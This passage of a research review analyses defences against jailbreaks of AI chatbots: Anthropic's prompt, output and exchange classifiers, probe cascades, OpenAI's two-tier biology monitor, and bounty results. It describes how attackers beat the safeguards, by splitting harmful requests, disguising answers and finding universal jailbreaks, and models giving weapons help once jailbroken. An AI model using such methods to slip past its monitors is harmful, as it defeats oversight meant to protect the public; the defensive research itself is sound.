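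The rules also gave the attackers advantages they would not have against a real service. They learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, while a real criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and trained the classifiers on the attacks that worked.

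### Should partial jailbreaks count?

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that he was disappointed that the challenge's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Protection against every jailbreak would surely be worth far more than protection against universal ones, and the invited testers had obtained many individual answers. Willison also gave the challenge's first question, about safety precautions, to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek R1, which answered it without any jailbreak.

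Anthropic estimates that a weapons project would require answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months. If so, a jailbreak that fails on several essential questions would leave a novice stuck.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a person with a helpful-only model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. Based on their best red-teamer, they assume that a person facing the classifiers gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time, and otherwise a half-detailed one that leads to success only 50% of the time. The chance of completing one step is then

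0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

With a 95% chance of success at each step, the chance of finishing 50 steps is about 8%. At 77% per step, it is about two in a million.

This model probably overstates how well the safeguards work, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but real people can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes. The 60% figure also comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

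Willison's objection is strongest where a few answers are enough. Someone who knows all but one step of a process could need only a partial jailbreak that works on that step. Anthropic concedes that it cannot be confident how much a short interaction might help, and that its protection is weaker against threats that require little guidance.

OpenAI's bounties that year still emphasized universal jailbreaks. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for such a prompt, $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts, and possibly smaller awards for partial successes.

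### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers switched on. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic's policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. Until then, Anthropic had released all its models under a lower standard, which relied on measures such as refusal training. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it could not rule it out and also wanted practice at running the protections.

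The classifiers screened both prompts and responses in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering other CBRN threats. Their constitution had a category between forbidden and clearly harmless, for legitimate uses that come close to the dangerous ones.

The red-teaming results from earlier in the year do not apply directly to this system. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives, and that either difference could make them easier to defeat. Before the release, it tested them against known attacks. They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. People who attacked the new classifiers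 directly found several methods that worked, though mostly with much poorer answers, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for these methods.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to fail sometimes and planned to repair them quickly. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it, and the developers retrain the classifier on those. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 old red-teaming prompts. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the false-positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. With such repairs, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five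 to ten.

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards can also make the chatbot less competent. Anthropic tested this by giving a planning task related to biological weapons to 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. One group had only internet search, another also had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a working jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though technical problems had given it an extra day. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result.

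### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI had already added a reasoning monitor, a model that works through intermediate steps before classifying a case, to its o3 and o4-mini models. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor detects prompts about dangerous materials and has the models withhold harmful advice. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, it took this precaution without firm evidence that the model would help a novice cause severe harm.

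OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, outlines a monitor with two tiers. A fast topic classifier first decides whether content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor classifies the response as help with weapons, risky help with research that could also be used to make weapons, or only general scientific explanation. The system then blocks the response or shows it to the user.

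The topic classifier runs at several points in each turn and checks the user's messages, the chatbot's calls to outside tools and its final answer. The reasoning monitor receives only what the topic classifier has marked as biology, and it mainly classifies the response. The system card does not specify how much of the earlier conversation is included with that response, so it is unclear whether the monitor counts as an exchange classifier.

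OpenAI's arrangement saves money because most conversations have nothing to do with biology and never reach the expensive monitor. Anthropic's two classifiers, by contrast, both read ordinary traffic in full. In OpenAI's design, anything the topic classifier misses also skips the monitor. OpenAI therefore set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and accepted more false alarms.

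| Tier | What it looks for | Share it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything related to biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous help, among other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Wrong flags from the reasoning monitor matter more because they can block a legitimate answer. The monitor's test was deliberately hard, using borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so its figures do not measure performance on everyday questions. The topic classifier's test resembled normal traffic, so multiplying the two catch rates would not give a meaningful figure for the whole system.

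OpenAI also noted that users might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in its visible steps, even if the system then blocked the final answer. It thought this material was unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

In August, OpenAI put the same two tiers on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the reasoning versions of GPT-5. For people who use these models through another developer's software, OpenAI described two ways to time the check. If it has already flagged a user, it may hold back the whole response until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model writes and interrupt the answer if necessary.

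Outside testing provided good evidence that checking the response catches many jailbreaks that get past the model's refusal training. On the red-teaming platform Gray Swan, people made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples covering all six types of jailbreak in the reports. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two turned out to be grading errors. However, these testers were mainly trying to get harmful content out of the model, which is easier than getting it past the monitor as well.

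When the UK AI Security Institute tested the full system, OpenAI let its testers see the monitor's reasoning and the policy it applied, which ordinary attackers could not see. Over four rounds of testing and repair, the testers found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them. On GPT-5, they found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusal training without making its answers worse, but the monitor flagged the output. One other jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. The company argued that anyone developing that jailbreak on the public service would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

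## January 2026: judging the response together with its prompt

In Anthropic's 2025 design, one classifier checked only the prompt and another checked only the response. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that attackers could exploit this split. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. Llama Guard and the transcript classifier of Wang and colleagues had also used both sides of the conversation, but the transcript classifier could run only after the answer was finished, while the exchange classifier runs as the chatbot writes.

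### Two weaknesses of separate classifiers

Government testers gave some of the early warnings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute attacked several versions of the classifiers before and after release. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including unprotected versions of the models, internal documentation and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses one by one, but a universal jailbreak that disguised the conversation led the company to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards. The announcement did not describe the new structure, although an exchange classifier would be consistent with this account.

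Cunningham and colleagues divide the attacks on the older design into two classes:

- **Reconstruction attacks** spread a harmful request across a larger, harmless-looking text, so that no part of it looks harmful to the prompt filter. The chatbot then puts the request back together and answers it.
- **Output obfuscation attacks** get the chatbot to disguise its answer, so that the response looks harmless to a classifier that has not read the prompt.

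Many disguised responses can be understood without the prompt. If a chatbot answers in a well-known encoding, for instance, anyone who recognises the encoding can read the answer, and developers can train an output classifier to do the same. It is harder to catch a response whose harmful meaning depends on the prompt. No amount of training on responses alone would fully solve this.

Sharma and colleagues had trained their prompt filter to block attempts to set up a code. But if an attacker hid the request well enough to get past that filter, the output classifier had to judge the answer without seeing the prompt it needed to interpret it.

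### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a conversation tends to make the chatbot less competent. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4, reasoning before it answered, normally got 74.2% of them right. Under two attacks that each broke up the request and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49%.

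The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the lower of these results is not much better than that. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is roughly

(score − 25) / 75

This gives about 66% normally, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the more damaging one. Someone relying on the chatbot through a long project would get many wrong answers. However, neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt, so these figures do not show how much performance would drop with the kind of disguise output classifiers are least able to detect.

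Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had named this loss of ability in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade for quality, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, where the right answers are known. They then used eight existing jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and accuracy fell by up to 92%.

Anthropic had used this loss in its argument that Claude Opus 4 was adequately protected. Some of the evidence came from the public challenge in February 2025, where Anthropic reported that successful answers averaged 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. That gap probably overstates the loss, because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

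Cunningham and colleagues were still worried because one of their two attacks left the model with far more of its ability than the other, and they thought attackers could probably find methods that preserved even more. An attacker can discard a jailbreak that ruins the answers and look for a better one. A company can therefore count only on the loss of ability under the least damaging jailbreak that works, and the average loss over many jailbreaks is a poor guide to that.

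Later evidence supports this concern. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7% on average, and lost only 2% under the strongest automated jailbreak in the study. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5, an older model, without a jailbreak.

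More capable models lose less partly because they are better at decoding disguised text. Reasoning still suffers more than recall, with an average loss across all the models of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that needs little reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. The study covered only Claude models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, still recommended that companies stop relying on a meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a leading model is safe. If companies can't rely on that loss, it is more important for classifiers to stop the disguised answer.

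### How the exchange classifier works

The exchange classifier is a language model that follows the conversation from the beginning:

1. It scores the prompt on its own before the chatbot answers, as a prompt filter does.
2. While the chatbot writes, the classifier takes in the response in batches of tokens. It judges each batch in the context of the prompt and everything the chatbot has written so far.
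3. If the score crosses the threshold at any point, the system can stop the response.

The system stores the results of earlier computations, so the classifier does not have to process the prompt again for each batch. In Anthropic's 2025 sample of real exchanges, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average response about 600. A classifier that checked such a response in 20 batches and started from scratch each time would process about 390,000 tokens. With stored results, it would process each of the 19,900 tokens once.

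Cunningham and colleagues expected that judging the response together with its prompt would help against both kinds of attack. A scattered request is often easier to detect once the chatbot starts to answer, because the response puts the pieces back together. The reassembled text often resembles the kinds of code that the prompt filter was already trained to block. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the prompt, because the prompt may explain the disguise.

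The researchers found that their ordinary prompt filter also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it as the exchange classifier without any special training. They could have kept a separate output classifier as an extra layer, but chose to test the simpler system.

Reading the prompt also exposes an exchange classifier, unlike an output classifier, to the attacker's own words, which may include text meant to mislead it. Government testers had already found that some such text got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, a weakness Anthropic said it had fixed.

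Another danger is that a classifier given both the prompt and the response may base its decision almost entirely on the prompt. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found this problem in the first version of a small, open exchange classifier. They tested it on 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but only one became harmful partway through. The classifier flagged the harmful response and passed the safe one in 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

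The classifier never flagged only the safe response in a pair. If it had been judging the responses badly, it would probably have made that mistake at least a few times, so Lenin and colleagues concluded that it was relying on the prompt, which was the same for both responses. It also tended to flag harmful responses too early, typically 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

The cause was in the training data, where nearly 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the very first token, so the classifier could do well in training by learning which prompts usually led to harmful answers. The team then trained a copy of the classifier on about 106,000 new responses, most of which were matched safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, and averaged the copy with the original. False positives fell by 38% on six public test sets, and the averaged classifier caught more harmful responses.

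Cunningham and colleagues did not report a test with matched pairs. They had trained their classifier as a prompt filter, so it may have relied on the prompt in a similar way. However, it was much larger than HaloGuard, and a classifier that relied only on the prompt would have little advantage when the prompt looked harmless. The system's performance against people trying to defeat it is better evidence on this point.

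### The red-teaming protocol

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bug bounty in which people attacked the old and new designs. Participants tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. They could send queries to the protected chatbot through its developer interface, and they reported how long each successful attack had taken to develop. They earned more for attacks that got more of the questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

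Grading followed the method of Sharma and colleagues, in which an answer passed if its score for key details was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

The researchers defined a *high-risk vulnerability* as an attack that passed on at least six of the eight questions. An attack that drew half the expected detail on six questions would therefore count, even though one that drew complete answers to only five would not. The definition partly accounts for lost ability, because an attack that left the chatbot too confused to give half the expected detail would fail. But this kind of grading cannot reliably distinguish useful instructions from background knowledge, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledged, so some answers that passed may have had little practical use.

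The main result was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries participants sent. This adjusts for the old design having received about three times as much testing. To exclude people who were using the free access for something else, the researchers counted queries only from users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries.

The team set both designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so that neither could look more secure just by refusing more.

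### Did the new design do better?

The exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query:

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Model that judged prompts | Trained from Claude Haiku 3.5 | Trained from Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Model that judged responses | A smaller internal model | Same model as for prompts |
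| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 |
| Attacks that passed on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to develop those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing cost of the classifiers | 100% | 150% |

Anthropic summarised this as a cut of "more than half" in successful jailbreaking attempts. That accurately describes the test results, but the numbers are too small to show that the new design caused the drop.

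Participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in total, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries. If the two designs were equally secure and each vulnerability was equally likely to turn up on any query, about 3.7 of the 15 would be expected on the exchange classifier. The chance of two or fewer is

P(0, 1 or 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), for k = 0 to 2, ≈ 0.25

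where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k vulnerabilities out of 15. A result at least this good would therefore occur about one time in four even if the new design made no difference. By a standard calculation of the 95% confidence interval, the results are compatible with anything from a 95% reduction in the rate to a doubling of it.

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent. One skilled person can find several related attacks, so the result could change if that person joined or left a campaign. Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort. Someone who uses software to send thousands of small variations makes far more queries than someone who thinks carefully about each attempt.

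The drop from four fully universal attacks, those that passed on all eight questions, to one is even weaker evidence of improvement. At the old design's rate, the 226,000 queries made against the new design would have produced about 1.3 such attacks, so finding one is close to what would be expected if nothing had changed.

The development times look more impressive, but the 100 hours come from a single attack, and all of the times are the participants' own estimates. Even if the designs were equally hard to defeat, there would be a one-in-five chance that the slowest of the five fully universal attacks was the one against the exchange classifier. The 27-hour average for the old design is also well below the 50 hours that winners of the 2025 public challenge averaged against similar classifiers. Such times evidently depend a lot on the questions, the settings and the people involved.

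The new design achieved its result while refusing fewer requests. In the first week after each system went live, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older pair. Mistaken refusals may still be more frequent than average on some questions, such as those from biologists, as they were for chemists in 2025.

### Different models behind the classifiers

The two systems also protected different chatbots. An attack has to get past the chatbot's refusal training as well as the classifiers, and Opus 4's training might simply have been harder to get past than Sonnet 3.7's.

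Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't believe this affected the comparison much, because Sharma and colleagues had shown that security depends mainly on the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' replay of old red-teaming prompts does point in that direction, since refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers brought it down to 0.5%.

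This is good evidence that refusal training contributed little against those prompts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of switching chatbots, because the models in that test differed in refusal training, while Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 may also differ in how well they follow complicated instructions. A more capable chatbot might be easier to exploit because it can keep up a disguise and still give a detailed answer, as the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest. In that case, the exchange classifier was tested under harder conditions, and its real advantage would be greater than the test showed. If Opus 4 was better at refusing, the advantage would be smaller. The published results do not show which effect was larger.

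The footnote does not address another difference, the size of the model judging the responses. The old system used a smaller model for this than the new one, which used a model trained from Claude Haiku 3.5 to judge both prompts and responses. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model on the responses, whether or not it also saw the prompt. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to run the same model on responses alone and then on whole exchanges, with the same chatbot behind both. The 2024 comparison between the transcript classifier and its rivals had not separated them either.

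The case for the exchange classifier therefore rests more on reasoning than on the count of 13 against 2. Some disguised answers cannot be recognised without the prompt, so a classifier needs the prompt to have a chance of catching them. The red-teaming results are consistent with this, as are the results for the two later systems in the same paper. Those systems also judged whole exchanges and had vulnerability rates at least as low, although the researchers had by then changed half of the questions and the rewards. Anthropic evidently found the case convincing, since by May 2026 it was using an exchange classifier to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

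The larger model was also the main reason the new classifier needed 50% more compute to run than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked for ways to judge whole exchanges with less compute.

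## January 2026: making response screening cheap enough for all traffic

The exchange classifier used as much computation per token on a soup recipe as on a question about nerve agents, even though nearly every conversation it checked was harmless. To reduce this waste, Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, so that the large one checked only suspicious exchanges. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers that the chatbot has already computed.

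### The two-stage cascade

Engineers call the first arrangement a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which decides whether to block it. The first stage can tolerate false alarms but has to catch nearly every real attack, so Anthropic's researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data. The first tier of OpenAI's two-tier monitor from 2025 makes the same trade-off, but it screens for a topic rather than for jailbreak attempts.

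The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the total is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses a little under half as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1), or about 77%, of that compute.

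Overall, the new system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but the cascade was not the main reason. The researchers had also built the second stage from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software around it more efficient. These changes alone made the large classifier three times cheaper, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. (The rounded figures above would suggest 2.3.)

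Even if the first stage passed nothing on, the system would still use a third as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. Going below that required a first stage that used less compute.

The cheaper system held up about as well as the exchange classifier. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty sent it 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight CBRN questions. The rate of vulnerabilities per query was almost exactly the same as for the exchange classifier, but participants needed less time to find one, 33 hours on average. No attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

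However, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can evidently end without a universal jailbreak even when skilled attackers can find one.

### What a linear probe reads

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. The model uses them to choose the next token and then has little further use for most of them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

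z(t) = w · a(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t. Training sets the list of weights w and the constant b. The second line turns the score z(t) into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%.

The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds only the weighted sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

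*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already combined probes with language models in a cascade. At about the same time, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried probes on prompts that asked about biological weapons. Their better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the chatbot's size. They also noted that a probe can produce its score while the chatbot is writing, whereas a separate classifier adds at least a short delay.

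One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so a few dangerous lines in a long document barely affected the result. It did worse than even the smallest classifier tested. A probe that scored each token and kept a running average did much better.

### Training the probe to wait for evidence

The probe must score every token, but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. This causes problems when a harmful conversation starts harmlessly.

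Suppose two people ask the same opening question about how pesticides work. One goes on to ask about gardening and the other about making a weapon. The activations during the shared opening are identical, but the label is "harmless" for one conversation and "harmful" for the other. If training weights every token equally, the probe's lowest-error prediction is a 50% chance that the opening is harmful.

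Flagging an exchange before anyone has said anything dangerous would interrupt many people with harmless questions about gardening. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 learned to predict from the earliest tokens whether the full response would be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues wanted their probe to classify the opening as harmless and switch to harmful only when the harm appeared, so they made two changes to the training.

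The first was to average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [ z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15) ] / 16

Averaging the scores prevents one odd token from causing a whole answer to be flagged. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. Without averaging, the score of 8 would correspond to a probability of more than 99.9%. Harmful passages usually produce high scores over many tokens in a row, so their average stays high.

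The second change was to give the most suspicious tokens the most importance:

loss = Σ m(t) × penalty( y, p̄(t) )

m(t) = e^(z̄(t)) / Σ e^(z̄(s))

As before, y is the label, and the penalty is large when the probability is far from it. p̄(t) is the probability that corresponds to the averaged score. The sum in the second line runs over all the scored tokens s in the exchange, so the importances m(t) add up to 1. (The general formula divides each score by a "temperature", which the researchers set to 1.)

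Suppose the averaged score in the weapons conversation is −4 during the opening and 3 once the dangerous instructions begin. Each token in the dangerous part then counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much as a token in the opening. The probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even though the conversation is labeled "harmful".

In the gardening conversation, the highest-scoring tokens again count most, but every high score is a mistake, so training corrects it strongly. This suits streaming, where a single false alarm is enough to end an answer.

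Each change made the probe harder to get past, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the 2025 method, which gradually shifted the training towards the highest score so far. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over much shorter or longer stretches. When the probe is running, the researchers replace the 16-token average with a running average that blends each new score with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number.

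### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. With every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the second-stage classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The probe read all of the chatbot's layers, and it did worse when it read fewer. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other classifiers.

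Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two ordinary classifiers helped only a little. The probe appears to help more because it makes different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. When the researchers ranked the jailbreak attempts by each detector's harmfulness score, the probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the other classifier's did.

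Some invented scores show why this matters. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with an average above 0:

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that fools the classifier | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | Blocked |
| Toxicologist's question that misleads the probe | 2 | −5 | −1.5 | Allowed |
| Jailbreak that fools both | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | Allowed |

Averaging corrects the first two mistakes but not the third. Two detectors that usually fail on the same exchanges would make many mistakes like the third, so combining them would help little.

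Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can trick a chatbot into a bad answer more easily than control its internal activations. This is plausible, but the test on old exchanges is weak evidence for it, since the attackers in those exchanges were not trying to defeat the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might be relatively weak under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

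The test favored the detector in other ways too. An attack counted as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even after most of the harmful answer had appeared. The researchers also chose the mix of scores that worked best on the test exchanges, although an equal mix of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores did nearly as well.

### The production system

The final design puts the probe first and the Haiku classifier second:

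1. The probe scores every exchange while the chatbot writes.
2. If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the classifier.
3. The system combines the two scores, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

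The probe adds almost no compute, so the system needs roughly as much as running the classifier on 5.5% of traffic, about 18 times less than running it on everything. In the test on old exchanges, a similar cascade had outperformed the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the compute, but only by escalating far fewer exchanges.

The cascade saves compute, but a jailbreak that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier. If the system always averaged both scores, the classifier could sometimes catch a jailbreak that the probe had missed. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could score slightly better than its strongest classifier used alone, because the weak first stage screened out many exchanges that the strong one would have flagged by mistake. They cautioned that this advantage might disappear against attackers who learned to avoid triggering the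 first stage.

### Four systems compared

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
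| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The table gives computation as a percentage of what the old pair of classifiers used, not of what Claude uses. The 2025 classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the chatbot's computation. If the old pair in the table added about as much, the production system would add 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a chatbot that uses less computation, because the classifier would still use the same amount.

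Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The comparison is with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% in the table comes from the first week of live traffic for a later version of the same design, which covered all CBRN weapons. Compared with that version, the drop is about 32%. The production system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade did.

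The two measurements differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.073% was real progress. The fall in cost is much clearer and is the paper's main achievement. The table suggests that the cheapest system is also the hardest to defeat, but that result depends on a single vulnerability.

### The final red-teaming campaign

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

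"No universal jailbreak" here means that no attack got at least half the expected detail on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, so it would count as universal under some of the looser definitions that other testers use.

At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging. But it could easily be luck. Participants found 14 such vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, and the production system received 22.2% of the queries. If the systems were equally secure, the chance that it would account for at most one of the 14 is

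P(0 or 1) = 0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

A result this good would therefore occur about 15% of the time even if nothing had improved. The comparison with the two-stage cascade is even weaker evidence of improvement, because a result at least that good would occur about half the time if the two systems were equally secure.

The evidence is better that the three newer systems, which all judge whole exchanges, are as a group harder to defeat than the old pair. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. By the same kind of calculation, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The cautions about the exchange classifier's result apply here too, because the models and chatbots also differed and one skilled person may have made several of the discoveries.

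Before testing the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic had changed the bounty in ways that could push the results in either direction. Participants could now see sample questions with their grading criteria, which should have made their job easier. But Anthropic also raised the rewards for universal attacks and lowered them for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so participants may have spent less time on attacks that worked on six or seven questions, which can raise the vulnerability count without being universal.

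The successful attack took 30 hours to develop. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery for each of the other systems took less time. But this system had only one discovery, and the quickest of 13 would probably be faster than a single one even if the systems were equally hard to defeat.

### Probes at other companies, and in later Claude models

Google reached a similar design for a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read only what the user sends. The researchers left probes on the chatbot's answers for future work. Harmful requests in this area are difficult for any classifier to detect because they look so much like ordinary programming and legitimate security work.

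The researchers trained their probes on short prompts because training on long ones would have cost more than ten times as much. Their main difficulty was that existing kinds of probe, trained this way, did badly on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are harmful and score 4 while the rest score −4. The average is −3.96, so the prompt looks almost perfectly safe. One of the new probes instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest, which here would be 4.

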